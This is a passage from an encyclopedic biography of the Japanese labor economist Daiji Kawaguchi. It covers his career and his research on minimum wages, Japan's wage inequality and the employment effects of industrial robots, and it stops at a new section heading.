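# Daiji Kawaguchi: career and research of a Japanese labor economist, from wages and skills to robots and AI

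## Education, university posts and professional roles

Daiji Kawaguchi (川口大司, born in Tokyo in 1971) is a labor economist and a professor at the University of Tokyo. He studies who works, how much, and for what pay, mostly in Japan. He is particularly interested in how people acquire skills and what employers will pay for them.

Kawaguchi's online publication list, *Working Papers*, includes a study of industrial robots and employment from 1978 to 2017 and another of AI and the productivity of taxi drivers. In October 2025 he wrote in *Nikkei*, Japan's leading business newspaper, that AI could bring a new kind of inequality in employment. The University of Tokyo announced the article in *AIと雇用 新たな格差に注意が必要* (2025). According to his University of Tokyo faculty profile, *川口 大司*, he currently studies how new technology and swings in the wider economy affect jobs and wages, and how these effects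 differ between workers.

### How an empirical labor economist works

This research uses microdata, which are records on individual workers, households or firms rather than published totals and averages. A published average can show that wages rose 2% in a year, but not whether everyone got 2% or whether the lowest-paid lost their jobs and so dropped out of the average. Some microdata follow the same people for years, which lets researchers compare a person's situation at different times. Economists often use these records to study human capital, the skills and knowledge that make a worker productive, built up through schooling, training and experience. It is called "capital" because learning is like an investment, in which people give up earnings now in the hope of earning more later. Researchers cannot observe human capital directly, so they infer it from years of school, years on the job,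 test scores and pay.

Results are often elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a 1% change in another. If employers cut staff by 3% when wages rise by 10%, the elasticity of employment with respect to wages is −0.3. Elasticities don't depend on currency or scale, so a reader can compare a Japanese elasticity with an American one.

While at Hitotsubashi University, Kawaguchi built a graduate course in labor economics around the problem of identifying causes without experiments. If workers who take an evening course earn more than those who do not, the course may have raised their pay, or ambitious people, who would have earned more anyway, may have been more likely to sign up. Economists can seldom run an experiment to find out, so they look for an instrumental variable, which shifts the cause under study but affects the outcome only through that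 cause. For example, a city might allocate scarce places on the course by lottery. If 60% of winners attend and 10% of losers find another way in, winning raises attendance by 50 percentage points. If winners later earn 2% more than losers on average, the course must have raised pay by about 4% (2% divided by 0.5) for those whose attendance depended on the lottery. This works because the draw is random and therefore unrelated to a person's earning power. The method fails if winning affects wages in any other way, for example if the city also finds jobs for the winners. The data alone can rarely rule that out, so most disputes over such studies are about the instrument.

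### Training and university posts

Kawaguchi earned a bachelor's degree in economics from Waseda University in Tokyo in 1994 and a master's in economics in 1996 from Hitotsubashi, a Tokyo university that specializes in the social sciences. He received his doctorate from Michigan State University in May 2002.

Kawaguchi's dissertation was *Earnings of Self-Employed Workers and Peer Effects among Teenagers* (2002). The labor economist David Neumark chaired the committee, which included Jeff Biddle and the econometrician Jeffrey Wooldridge. In the acknowledgements, Kawaguchi recalls wondering whether someone with so little experience of American society could study American labor markets as well as Americans do. Neumark told him to look at the public data, and all three essays use American data. Kawaguchi became interested in self-employment because his parents were self-employed.

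In the first essay, Kawaguchi studied why earnings rise more slowly with experience among the self-employed than among employees. Edward Lazear and Robert Moore, who reported this pattern in 1984, took it as evidence that employers underpay younger workers and overpay older ones so that workers won't risk dismissal by slacking, an incentive the self-employed don't need. Kawaguchi found the same pattern in newer data on white men from 1985 to 1998. A first year of experience raised hourly pay by about 11% among employees and about 7% among the self-employed. He argued that highly skilled people choose self-employment because it rewards skill more, though it is risky. They give up more earnings for each hour spent learning, so they learn less on the job and their earnings grow more slowly. He conceded that other theories could explain the same pattern, but supported his own with evidence that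 the self-employed start with more human capital and then train less. An earlier version, *Human Capital Accumulation of Salaried and Self-Employed Workers* (Kawaguchi 2001), won the Moriguchi Prize of Osaka University's Institute of Social and Economic Research, which hired him the following year.

In the second essay, Kawaguchi examines why people stay self-employed when, after ten years, they earn around a fifth less than comparable employees. One possible reason is that they like the work more. In the working-paper version, *Compensating Wage Differentials among Self-Employed Workers* (Kawaguchi 2002), about 65% of the self-employed liked their job very much, compared with about 45% of employees. Because cheerful people may simply be more likely to start businesses, he followed the same individuals as they moved into and out of self-employment. He estimated that a dollar earned in one's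 own business was worth as much as three to four dollars of wages, which he found surprisingly high.

The third essay is about whether teenagers' friends influence their substance use. The same difficulty arises, since teenagers who are already alike may choose each other as friends and behave alike for that reason. After controlling for many background characteristics and comparing siblings, Kawaguchi found significant peer effects. Randomly assigned peer groups, which he named as another solution, would have provided stronger evidence.

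He started at the Osaka institute in April 2002, a month before receiving his degree, and moved to the University of Tsukuba a year later. In July and August 2004 he visited the Australian National University. He became an associate professor at Hitotsubashi in April 2005, spent the year from August 2005 at the University of California, Berkeley, and was promoted to full professor at Hitotsubashi in April 2013. He joined the University of Tokyo in April 2016 and was a visiting scholar at the University of California, Irvine, in 2017–2018.

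Kawaguchi was dean of the University of Tokyo's Graduate School of Public Policy from 1 April 2024 to 31 March 2026, according to the university's *令和 6 年度 新部局長のご紹介* (2024). Masaki Taniguchi succeeded him on 1 April 2026, according to the university's *令和 8 年度 新部局長のご紹介* (2026). Some web pages, such as the biography at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, are out of date and still call Kawaguchi dean. The University of Tokyo's *KAWAGUCHI Daiji* now lists him as a professor in the Graduate School of Public Policy. RIETI also lists his professorship in the Graduate School of Economics.

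### Research institutes, journals and government committees

RIETI, the Research Institute of Economy, Trade and Industry, is a Japanese public policy research institute that opened in 2001 and works closely with the economy ministry. Its faculty fellows are university professors who do research there alongside their main job. They discuss their plan with officials before starting a project and present a draft paper for comment before finishing it. Kawaguchi's current project at RIETI, on labor policy for a sustainable economy, runs from May 2025 to October 2027.

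Kawaguchi also directed RIETI's policy evaluation program in the year to March 2026, according to the institute's *アニュアルレポート 2025/4 -2026/3* (2026). The program, one of seven that together contain most of the institute's projects, had eight projects that year. Its subject is evidence-based policymaking (EBPM), which means choosing and revising policies by their measured effects. Twice a year, the program directors meet senior ministry officials to hear what the officials would like to know.

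The sources differ on whether the fellowship ended. Hitotsubashi's record gives its start as September 2006. The University of Tokyo's *KAWAGUCHI, Daiji* lists it from 2006 with no end date, but Kawaguchi's September 2019 CV, *Daiji Kawaguchi*, lists it as ending in 2017. A break in the fellowship would explain the difference, as RIETI lists no project of his between May 2017 and June 2020.

Kawaguchi has been a research fellow of IZA, the Institute of Labor Economics, since February 2010. The Deutsche Post Foundation set up IZA in Bonn in 1998, and it grew into an international network of more than 2,000 economists. Fellows keep their university posts and circulate drafts in its discussion paper series, as Kawaguchi has often done. The Bonn institute has since closed. The foundation, which had lost its funding from the DHL Group and was turning to climate and sustainability, announced the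 closure in February 2025 in IZA's *Strategic Realignment of the Deutsche Post Stiftung* (2025). The network and its discussion papers moved to the Luxembourg Institute of Socio-Economic Research on 1 January 2026, as IZA (2025) had told its members in August 2025. IZA still carries Kawaguchi's profile under the network's new name, IZA@LISER.

Kawaguchi has also been a research associate at the Tokyo Center for Economic Research, an association of academic economists in Japan, since 2010. The center holds a joint conference with American and European research networks, and he took part in the December 2008 meeting in Tokyo.

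Kawaguchi became an associate editor of the *Japanese Economic Review* in 2013 and a co-editor in 2015. He co-edited the *Hitotsubashi Journal of Economics* from 2008 to 2016, then stayed on as an associate editor after leaving Hitotsubashi University. In 2015 he also became an associate editor of the *Journal of Economic Behavior and Organization*. His 2019 CV lists him as still serving at all three journals. He was also a board member of the Japanese Economic Association from 2014 to 2018, and joined the board of the Asian and Australasian Society of Labor Economists in 2017.

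Hitotsubashi University lists three appointments to government or government-affiliated bodies between 2008 and 2011:

- a Cabinet Office study group on the causes of widening wage gaps (December 2008 to July 2009);
- a committee for the labor and economy ministries on helping smaller firms to absorb minimum-wage increases (May to October 2010);
- a group on equal treatment of workers with different kinds of contract, at the Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training (October 2010 to March 2011).

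Before joining the minimum-wage committee, Kawaguchi had argued in *Nikkei* in March 2008 that help for the working poor should rely more on tax refunds than on the minimum wage.

### Prizes

In 2009, a Japanese-language book on foreign labor in Japan that Kawaguchi wrote with four colleagues won the Nikkei prize for books in economics. In November 2015, he received the Enjoji Memorial Prize for early- and mid-career economists. According to RIETI, the prize is sponsored by Nikkei and the Japan Center for Economic Research, a private institute. In 2016, the Japanese Economic Association gave him its Ishikawa Prize, which recognizes outstanding empirical and policy work, according to Keizai Seminar's *経済学の世界地図* (2026).

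Kawaguchi received two further honors in the winter of 2016–2017, the JSPS Prize and the Japan Academy's medal. The Japan Society for the Promotion of Science (JSPS), the country's main public funder of academic research, gives its prize to younger researchers in every field, and the Academy then awards its medal to a handful of them. Kawaguchi was one of six medalists that year. According to Univ Journal, the Academy chose them for excellent results and future promise. JSPS explained its own choice in *第13回（平成28年度）日本学術振興会賞受賞者及び授賞理由* (2016), crediting Kawaguchi with combining large-scale microdata and advanced statistical methods to explain inequality in the Japanese labor market, including why the country's wage distribution had stayed fairly stable and why the pay gap between college and high-school graduates had developed differently in Japan and the United States.

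## Research on skills, wages and labor-market policy

Kawaguchi's dissertation was partly about how much people learn when they work for themselves. He later studied why employers pay for training and whether they discriminate.

### Training and discrimination

Employers often pay to teach workers skills that other firms would also value. When changing jobs is slow or costly, an employer can raise a trained worker's pay by less than the new skill is worth and keep the difference. In a fully competitive labor market, the employer would have to raise pay by the skill's full value to keep the worker from leaving for a rival, and would never recover the cost of the training.

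Economists can rarely compare workers' productivity with their wages, because few firms record what each worker produces. Temporary help agencies record a close substitute, the fee that clients pay for each worker. In *Skill, Productivity and Wages* (2024), Kawaguchi, Xinwei Dong and Dean Hyslop compared these fees with wages at one agency. They found that training and experience raised fees more than wages, which gave the agency a reason to train workers. According to the University of Tokyo, Kawaguchi has also studied trainee IT engineers to see whether company-paid training benefits both the company and the worker.

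In *A Market Test of Sex Discrimination* (2007), Kawaguchi used panel data from Japanese firms to test a theory by the American economist Gary Becker. In the theory, prejudiced employers turn away women who would bring in more than they cost. Other employers can then hire these women at low wages, so firms with more women should earn higher profits. Kawaguchi found that they did, but the relationship was too weak to explain much of the pay gap between men and women.

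### The minimum wage

Japan sets a separate minimum wage in each of its 47 prefectures. Comparing employment across prefectures can hide any job losses from higher minimum wages, because officials tend to raise the minimum more where the local economy is strong.

Kawaguchi and his frequent co-author Yuko Mori, now an economist at Tsuda University, used a 2007 law to get around this problem. The law required full-time work at the minimum wage to pay at least as much as welfare benefits, which are higher where living costs are higher. In 2006 the minimum wage fell short in 12 prefectures, by between 17 yen an hour in Akita and 108 yen in Kanagawa. The government planned to close these gaps within about five years. Between 2007 and 2016 the minimum wage therefore rose by 26% in Tokyo and Kanagawa, but by only 12% in rural Tokushima.

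In *Estimating the Effects of the Minimum Wage Using the Introduction of Indexation*, Kawaguchi and Mori (2021) used each prefecture's 2006 gap as an instrumental variable. The gap predicts how much the minimum wage later rose, and it depends on living costs rather than on later changes in the demand for labor. They took employment data from a monthly government survey for 2002–2016 and limited the sample to people with no more than a high-school education, because few others earn close to the minimum.

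Among men aged 19 to 24 in this group, the elasticity of employment with respect to the minimum wage was −1.2. About 80% of these men had jobs, so a 10% increase in the minimum wage would lower that share by about 9 percentage points. For women and older men, the estimates were too imprecise to show whether employment rose or fell. Payroll records showed that the increases raised low wages, including those of some workers already earning up to 15% above the minimum.

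An elasticity of −1.2 is surprisingly large. American estimates for teenagers mostly lie between 0 and −0.3, and only 3.7% of workers in the Japanese payroll records earned less than 1.05 times the minimum. Kawaguchi and Mori offer two explanations. Other studies may understate job losses because governments raise minimum wages in good times. Also, Japanese employers could foresee the increases years ahead, so they had time to invest in equipment that replaced workers.

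The instrument also has a weakness, which Kawaguchi and Mori acknowledge. Even before the reform, young men's employment was growing faster in prefectures with large gaps, and young women's more slowly. They therefore estimated a separate trend for each prefecture and measured how far employment departed from it. This works only if the earlier trends would have continued without the reform. If the young men's faster growth was temporary, the method would count the slowdown as job losses caused by the reform.

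Kawaguchi and Mori (2024) issued a corrigendum to their paper in the same journal. In *最低賃金が雇用に与える影響*, a review of the evidence, the economist Hiroko Okudaira (2024) warns that some plus and minus signs in the paper's tables are misprints and advises checking them against the text and the list of corrections. Okudaira still reports the main finding as a significant fall in young men's employment.

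Kawaguchi had already drawn a policy conclusion from this research in an October 2012 column, which RIETI lists under the title "Raising Minimum Wages Would Deprive the Youth of Employment Opportunities". A few months later, Kawaguchi and Mori (2013), in *Minimum Wages and Youth Employment in Japan*, estimated an even larger elasticity of about −3 for 16- to 19-year-olds, only about 17% of whom worked. In a June 2021 article, Kawaguchi urged the government to pay the "utmost consideration" to employment when setting the minimum wage.

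Kawaguchi and Mori are more guarded in the 2021 study itself. They argue that the minimum-wage increases raised the pay of low-wage workers but reduced employment among less-educated young men, and they do not claim that minimum wages harm employment overall. They also argue that policymakers should worry about these young men because early joblessness does lasting damage to careers, especially in Japan. Since at least 2008, Kawaguchi has preferred tax refunds as a way to help the working poor.

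### Evidence on the other side

Many recent studies from other countries find that minimum wages destroy few or no jobs. In Japan, Yoshio Higuchi (2013) concluded that increases after the 2007 law did not reduce employment among non-regular workers, a group that includes part-time and temporary staff. Kawaguchi and Mori reply that Higuchi's estimate was negative. It was imprecise because the survey had only about 2,000 observations, too few when such a small share of workers earn the minimum. They argue that the American studies lack a source of minimum-wage increases unrelated to local conditions. They point out that two American studies with such a source also found large job losses.

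Another possible reason for the disagreement is that employers' power over wages varies by place. Where workers have few alternatives, an employer can pay them less than they bring in. A higher minimum wage then reduces the employer's profit, but each worker is still worth keeping. Okudaira, Miho Takizawa and Kenta Yamanouchi (2019) tested this on Japanese factories, measuring employers' power by the gap between what workers added to output and what they were paid. Minimum-wage increases reduced employment where competition for workers was strong, but had a small and statistically insignificant effect where it was weak.

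The most direct challenge comes from Kawaguchi's co-author Mori. In *Higher Minimum Wage, Stagnant Income?* (2025), Mori and Okudaira studied the same 2007 reform with payroll data and a different method. They counted jobs at each wage level and found that overall employment rose by about 0.63% for each 1% increase in affected workers' wages. Jobs with at most 25 hours a week increased, while jobs with longer hours decreased, mostly among women. Many married women in Japan keep their yearly income near ¥1 million to avoid losing tax and benefit advantages, so they work less when their hourly pay rises.

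These results make it hard to argue that the reform reduced employment in general, but they do not rule out the earlier findings. Total employment can rise while less-educated young men lose jobs, and replacing one long job with two short ones counts as a gain even if nobody works more. Motohashi's *Minimum Wages and Labour Market Dynamics* also found little evidence that minimum-wage increases made non-regular workers more likely to leave or lose their jobs.

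Other Japanese evidence is closer to Kawaguchi's view. Okudaira's review cites a meta-analysis of Japanese studies by 董 and 茨木 (2023), which found that minimum-wage increases significantly reduce employment. *Who Bears the Cost?* (2025), a study of a Japanese app for one-off shifts, found that employment in the affected wage range fell by 2 percentage points soon after the minimum wage rose.

The 2007 reform is of little use for studying the current increases, because the gaps between minimum wages and welfare benefits had closed by about 2012. The average minimum wage has risen by more than 4.5% a year since 2023. In *The Impact of Minimum Wage Increases in Japan*, Morikawa (2026) used a new instrument, the difference between a prefecture's minimum wage and those of its neighbors. Morikawa found that recent increases raised firms' average pay but reduced their employment and profit rates,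 with no sign of higher productivity. These findings add support for Kawaguchi's caution, though his own estimate of −1.2 applies to one small group in one period.

### Dismissals

Kawaguchi also wants Japan to adopt monetary settlement of dismissals. When a Japanese court rules a dismissal invalid, the worker legally still has the job, even if neither side wants to continue. Under monetary settlement, the law would let a payment end that worker's employment and would set rules for the amount. Kawaguchi called the need for this "pressing" in an August 2020 article. In December 2024, according to RIETI, he argued that settlements would make dismissal more transparent.

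As with the minimum wage, he is partly concerned about the young, and in 2013 he wrote that strict limits on dismissal hurt young workers. The usual reasoning is that a firm that cannot easily cut its existing staff in a downturn will hire fewer newcomers. The main objection to monetary settlement is that employers could buy their way out of unjustified dismissals. Workers would lose protection if the payment were small, but some might do better than they do now if it were large and predictable, since a worker who cannot afford a lawsuit may leave with little.

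### Technology and Japan's stable wages

Kawaguchi studied technology early in his research. In *Are Computers at Home a Form of Consumption or an Investment?* (2006), he asked whether people who use a computer at home build human capital that employers reward, or just enjoy using it. Because people who buy computers may already earn more, he used data on the same people over time.

He then studied the broader relationship between computers and pay. Wage inequality grew in the United States, Britain and Canada during the 1980s and 1990s, and many economists blamed skill-biased technical change, in which new technology raises demand for educated workers relative to others and so widens wage gaps. A computer may make an engineer more productive, for example, while taking over the work of a filing clerk. Other economists blamed weaker unions and minimum wages that failed to keep up with prices.

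Japan seemed to contradict the idea that computers widen wage inequality, because it had adopted the same computers as other countries but its wage distribution had barely changed. Some critics suspected the data, since the usual payroll survey does not record part-time workers' education and researchers therefore excluded them. Kawaguchi and Mori (2008), in *Stable Wage Distribution in Japan, 1982-2002*, used a household survey that covers every kind of worker, with about a million people in each of five survey years. They still found a stable distribution, with wages at all levels rising roughly 30% after inflation over the twenty years.

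Kawaguchi and Mori next separated changes in who was working from changes in pay for a given skill. They gave more weight to workers in the 2002 data who resembled the 1982 workforce in education, experience and years with their employer. The reweighted wage distribution for men was almost identical to the actual one in 1982. So men earned more in 2002 because they had more schooling and experience, while pay for a given level of schooling and experience stayed about the same.

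Their explanation was that the number of graduates had grown about as fast as the demand for them. A simplified version of their model is

log(graduate wage ÷ high-school wage) = D − (1/σ) × log(number of graduates ÷ number of high-school workers)

Here D stands for relative demand, which rises when technology favors graduates. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily employers can replace one group with the other. When σ is large, extra graduates hardly lower the graduate wage.

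In two hypothetical countries, graduates earn 40% more than high-school workers, and new technology alone would raise their relative wage by 10%. If σ is 2, a 1% rise in the relative number of graduates lowers their relative wage by 0.5%. In the first country, the relative number of graduates grows by 20%. This lowers their relative wage by about 10%, cancelling the effect of technology, so they still earn about 40% more. In the second country, the relative number grows by only 10%, which lowers their relative wage by about 5%, so they end up earning about 47% more. Inequality therefore grows only in the second country, even though technology changed demand equally in both.

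Japan's government strongly influenced how many people went to college. It expanded places until the mid-1970s, restricted them until about 1990 and then relaxed its rules. The number of graduates therefore varied widely between generations, which allowed Kawaguchi and Mori to compare age groups. Among workers in their forties, the relative number of graduates rose quickly and the graduates' wage advantage shrank. Among workers in their thirties, the relative number stagnated and the advantage grew slightly. The model predicts this pattern if older and younger workers cannot easily replace each other.

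The effect of technology was harder to measure. Kawaguchi and Mori estimated that the wage gap would have grown by 3.6% to 6.3% a year if the relative supply of graduates had stayed constant, but they call these figures imprecise. Overall supply grew along an almost straight line, and they assumed that technology did the same, so they could hardly separate the two effects with the data.

For more direct evidence, Kawaguchi and Mori compared industries. Those that invested more in information technology, or where more people used computers at work in 2002, had raised their ratio of graduates to high-school workers faster since 1982. The link appeared only after they adjusted for how many graduates each industry employed at the start, which is reasonable because an industry that already employs many graduates has less room to add more. They concluded only that Japan was "not necessarily a counter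 example", and predicted that the wage gap would start to widen once the growth in graduates slowed.

### The comparison with the United States

Kawaguchi and Mori then applied the same reasoning to both countries in *Winning the Race against Technology* (2014). They published a revised version in 2016 as *Why Has Wage Inequality Evolved So Differently between Japan and the US?* The race in the 2014 title is between education, which supplies skilled workers, and technology, which raises demand for them.

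Japanese college graduates earned about 42% more than high-school graduates in 1986 and about 40% more in 2008. In the United States, the gap grew from about 54% to about 92% over the same period. (The paper gives these gaps as logarithms: 0.35 and 0.34 for Japan, and 0.43 and 0.65 for the United States.) The relative supply of college graduates grew roughly twice as fast in Japan.

Kawaguchi and Mori trace much of this to birth rates. Japan's postwar baby boom lasted only from 1947 to 1949. The number of 18-year-olds later fell while colleges slowly added places, so a growing share of young people could attend. The American boom lasted until around 1960. Most American students attend state universities, which depend on taxpayers' money and could not expand quickly enough for the larger generations, so the share going to college gradually fell.

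Kawaguchi and Mori simulated an American economy in which the supply of graduates had grown as it did in Japan. The graduate wage advantage, measured in logarithms, rose by 0.15 instead of 0.23. On this estimate, supply explains about a third of the difference between the two countries.

The other two-thirds comes from demand for graduates, which grew more slowly in Japan than in the United States even though Japan had the same technology available. The model cannot show why, because it has no direct measure of technology and counts as demand any change in wages that supply does not explain. The slower growth could reflect how firms used computers, what they traded or how they set pay.

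Kawaguchi's other studies suggest that pay-setting played a part. Japanese firms traditionally reward long service. Kambayashi, Kawaguchi and Yokoyama (2008), in *Wage distribution in Japan, 1989–2003*, found that the rewards for both education and years with an employer had fallen, which narrowed the pay gaps between groups of workers. Among men, however, pay within groups had become more unequal. Yamada and Kawaguchi (2012), in *Changing Unchanged Inequality*, found that a falling reward for skills useful only at one's own firm had held inequality down during Japan's long stagnation. Inequality among full-time men fell in the 1990s and rose in the 2000s. Much of the later rise occurred because more of these men were educated and experienced, and pay varies more among such workers.

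The quality of education may matter as well as the number of graduates. College graduates have a smaller wage advantage in Japan than in the United States, even though Japan has always had a smaller share of them, which should raise their pay. Kawaguchi and Mori suggest that Japanese high schools may be unusually good, or Japanese colleges unusually poor. They expect technology and globalization to keep raising demand for graduates, and think inequality in Japan will depend on whether colleges can produce enough graduates with the skills employers want.

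## Industrial robots and employment in Japan

Kawaguchi and Mori's model of wage inequality had no direct measure of technology. Industrial robots are programmable machines that do factory tasks such as welding car bodies or placing parts on circuit boards. Researchers can measure this technology more directly by counting the robots and, in Japan, working out what they cost.

### From computers to robots

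*Adoption of Automation Technology and Labor Substitution* (Adachi, Kainuma and colleagues, 2019), a Japanese-language paper that Kawaguchi co-wrote, compared local labor markets across Japan. It followed an approach that the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo had developed for the United States, where robots seemed to reduce both employment and wages. In Japan, places that adopted more robots had more manufacturing jobs, but robot adoption had no clear relationship with total employment.

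Technology then became a regular part of Kawaguchi's funded research. RIETI lists the subjects of his June 2020 to May 2023 project as job stability, gender inequality, the minimum wage and the effect of new technology on employment. A government grant for roughly the same years funded research on population aging. In the final report, *Program evaluation of labor and family policies in the aging society*, Kawaguchi (2024) named immigration, family policy and technology policy as responses to a shrinking workforce. The detailed results are about parental leave and wage inequality, but its publication list includes his main robot study.

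A third grant funded research on new technology itself from April 2022 to March 2025. It was worth ¥42.6 million, according to *New technology and employment*, its entry in KAKEN, Japan's public database of research grants. Besides robots, the team studied AI, electronic trading between firms and the effects of power shortages.

### Robot prices as an instrument

Kawaguchi wrote his main robot study, *Robots and Employment*, with Daisuke Adachi, then at Yale University, and Yukiko Saito of Waseda University. It first appeared as a RIETI working paper in 2020, and the *Journal of Labor Economics* published the final version in 2024.

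Industries that buy many robots often hire many workers too, but this does not show that robots create jobs. The 2020 paper gives the example of Toyota City, where Toyota has factories. When the yen falls, demand for Toyota's cars rises, and the factories need more robots and more workers. Employment might have grown even faster without the robots.

Acemoglu and Restrepo dealt with this problem by using robot adoption in European industries as an instrumental variable for adoption in the same industries in the United States. European adoption should reflect advances in robotics rather than demand for American products. This approach does not suit Japan, which installed robots rapidly in the 1980s, long before other rich countries, leaving no obvious country to compare it with.

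Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito used robot prices instead. The Japan Robot Association surveys Japanese robot makers every year. From 1978, its tables give the number and value of robots shipped, by the industry that bought them and the task they do. The economists digitized these tables and divided value by number to get an average robot price for each task. The price of welding robots fell steadily, while the price of assembly robots fell much less. Much of the fall in welding robot prices came from technical advances, such as the replacement of hydraulic motors with electric ones.

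These prices matter differently to different industries. In 1982, welding robots accounted for about 46% of robot spending by makers of cars and other transport machinery, but only 3% of spending by makers of electrical machinery, who spent 76% on assembly robots. The robot price for each industry is a weighted average:

log(industry's robot price) = sum over tasks of [task's share of the industry's initial robot spending × log(price of robots for that task)]

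If welding robots become 10% cheaper and other prices stay the same, the robot price falls by nearly 5% for transport machinery but by only about 0.3% for electrical machinery. The weights stay at their initial values, so an industry's later purchases cannot change them.

Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito then asked whether employment grew faster in industries where robot prices fell faster. They compared 13 broad industries from 1982 to 2017, using employment data from a five-yearly national survey of about a million people. They accounted for lasting differences between industries and nationwide changes from year to year. They also adjusted for each industry's imports, production abroad, investment in other technology and mix of workers.

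### Why cheaper robots could add jobs

In a 2021 column that RIETI reprinted, the three economists reported that a 1% fall in the robot price raised the number of robots by 1.54% and employment by 0.44%. Dividing the unrounded figures (0.437 by 1.542) shows that 1% more robots raised employment by about 0.28%. Robots and labor were therefore gross complements, meaning that a fall in the price of robots raised the use of labor once output had adjusted.

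Two opposing effects produce this result. Cheaper robots replace some workers (the substitution effect), but they also lower costs, which can raise output and therefore employment (the scale effect). Suppose a factory needs 100 workers to make 100 machines a day, and robots take over the work of ten, so that 90 workers can make the same number. If lower prices raise sales by 20%, the factory needs 108 workers and employment grows. If sales rise by only 5%, it needs about 95.

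In their October 2022 manuscript, Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2022) found evidence of a scale effect. A 1% fall in an industry's robot price raised its output by about 0.6%. It also lowered the industry's product prices by about 0.26%, but only when they excluded electrical machinery, whose price series was less consistent.

Robots make up a small share of production costs, so it may seem odd that a 1% price cut could raise employment by as much as 0.44%. The model in the manuscript explains this by treating the price as a sign of wider technical progress. Leaving aside changes common to all industries, it implies that

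change in employment = −(loss from tasks moving to robots) + (ε − σ) × (fall in unit cost)

Here ε measures how strongly customers respond to a lower product price, and σ measures how easily a manufacturer can substitute one task for another. When engineers improve robots, the robots usually become both cheaper and able to do more tasks. The additional tasks can lower unit costs far more than the price cut alone. The estimate of 0.44 therefore reflects both changes, so a subsidy that made the same robots 1% cheaper would probably have a smaller effect.

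### What the method assumes

The method requires robot prices to fall because of technology, not events in the industries that buy the robots. Large buyers could influence prices by getting discounts or by allowing robot makers to produce more cheaply, and the electrical and transport machinery industries bought 68% of the robots sold in Japan in 2017, by value. Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito therefore recalculated each industry's robot price without its own purchases, and then from export prices alone. The effect on employment stayed between 0.4% and 0.53%. Leaving out the largest buyers did not change the overall result either.

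The method also assumes that an industry's initial mix of robots is unrelated to other causes of its later employment growth. This is harder to check. Carmakers, for example, used many welding robots and may have added workers for reasons the adjustments miss, such as better car designs. With only 13 industries, one or two unusual ones could strongly affect the results, so the test that leaves out the largest buyers is especially important.

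Measuring prices over forty years is difficult too, because a robot made in 2017 can do much more than one made in 1978. The results were similar when the three economists adjusted for quality. The prices cover only the robot, which makes up about a third of the cost of a complete system, so the economists had to assume that the other equipment became cheaper at a similar rate.

### Local labor markets and the American comparison

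To compare Japan with the United States, Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito also studied commuting zones, groups of municipalities linked by commuting, each treated as one local labor market. They used each zone's mix of industries to estimate how many robots it had gained over 15 years, and used falling robot prices as the instrument.

In the working paper and the 2021 column, one more robot per 1,000 workers raised local employment by 2.2%. The increase is 1.94% in the results table of the 2022 manuscript, although the introduction still gives 2.2%. Acemoglu and Restrepo's comparable estimate for the United States is a fall of about 1.6%. The Japanese estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1% to 3.8%.

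The 2022 manuscript gives these effects of one more robot per 1,000 workers in a Japanese commuting zone:

| Outcome | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Total employment | +1.9% |
| Manufacturing employment | +5.9% |
| Employment outside manufacturing | No clear effect |
| Population | +1.8% |
| Share of the population in work | No clear effect |
| Average hours per worker | −1.9% |
| Average hourly wage | +4.0% |

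Workers' hours fell, but their total earnings rose by about 2%. Hourly wages rose by 3.4% for high-school graduates and 4.3% for university graduates, a difference that fits skill-biased technical change. Employment rose for every group in the study except workers aged 50 or over, for whom there was no clear effect.

Local employment grew mostly because the population grew, and the share of people with jobs hardly changed. In the 2020 paper, Adachi and colleagues suggest that robots worked "like a magnet", keeping workers from leaving for other regions. If so, some of the job gains in places with many robots were losses to other parts of Japan. The comparison between industries has a similar limit, because it measures growth in one industry relative to others. Neither the regional nor the industry comparison shows how much robots changed employment in Japan as a whole.

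The three economists have offered several reasons why Japan and the United States might differ. In 2020 and 2021 they emphasized exports, arguing that cheaper production let Japanese carmakers and electronics firms sell more abroad. But in their 2022 manuscript, a fall in robot prices had no clear effect on exports, while sales within Japan rose. They concluded that other countries might also gain jobs from robots by selling more at home.

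Adachi and colleagues got the same main findings when they left out workers who made robots, so the findings don't depend on jobs in Japan's own robot factories. They suggest that Japan adopted robots so early because long-term employment, pay that rises with seniority and unions organized by company may have given workers less reason to resist. They doubt that having robot makers nearby explains the early adoption.

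In *Robots increase employment*, a summary for the University of Tokyo, Kawaguchi suggests that timing mattered. Japanese manufacturers adopted robots in the 1980s, when production was growing and a shortage of workers limited them. This is plausible, but the 2022 manuscript mentions suggestive evidence that the employment gains came in the later part of the period, after that growth had ended.

The difference in method is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The 2019 study followed the American approach more closely and still found no job losses in Japan. Robert Dekle, working independently with other instruments, also concluded in 2020 that robots had increased Japanese employment. In Germany, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that robots reduced manufacturing jobs but added jobs in services.

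### A tax break for robots

Kawaguchi next studied individual firms in *Robots on Sale* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2024), which used a change in Japanese tax law. Smaller firms could already deduct part of the cost of new equipment early, which delays tax and makes investment cheaper. In January 2014 the government extended this kind of benefit to larger firms, and for about two years it let them deduct the full cost at once. Larger firms lost the benefit in 2017.

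No existing data showed which firms had bought robots, so the three economists designed a survey with RIETI and Tokyo Shoko Research, a credit-rating company. They asked 13,000 manufacturers with at least 50 employees to list their purchases since 2010, and 1,681 replied. Because a low response rate can distort results, they sent reminders to a random half of the firms that had not yet answered. The reminders brought in more replies, but the firms that received them reported about as many robots as the others. This suggests that the firms that never answered did not differ much from those that did, at least in the number of robots they owned.

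Firms bought more robots when they qualified for the tax break. Their employment and sales rose significantly within one to three years of buying their first robot. When Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito used the tax break as an instrument, they again found that robots increased both.

This second estimate is hard to believe because, taken literally, it implies that firms that bought a robot because of the tax break more than doubled their workforce. A likely reason is that the tax break also covered other machinery and software. If firms hired people to work with that equipment, the estimate would wrongly include those hires. Large firms may also have grown faster than small ones in those years for unrelated reasons. The study is therefore better evidence that tax breaks lead firms to buy robots than of how many jobs the robots create.

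South Korea made the opposite change in 2018, cutting its automation tax credit for large firms from 7% to 3%. According to ITIF (2026), an American think tank that opposes robot taxes, Korean industries then reduced robot installations by 28% relative to Japanese industries, with no significant effect on average employment.

### Power looms and the factories that closed

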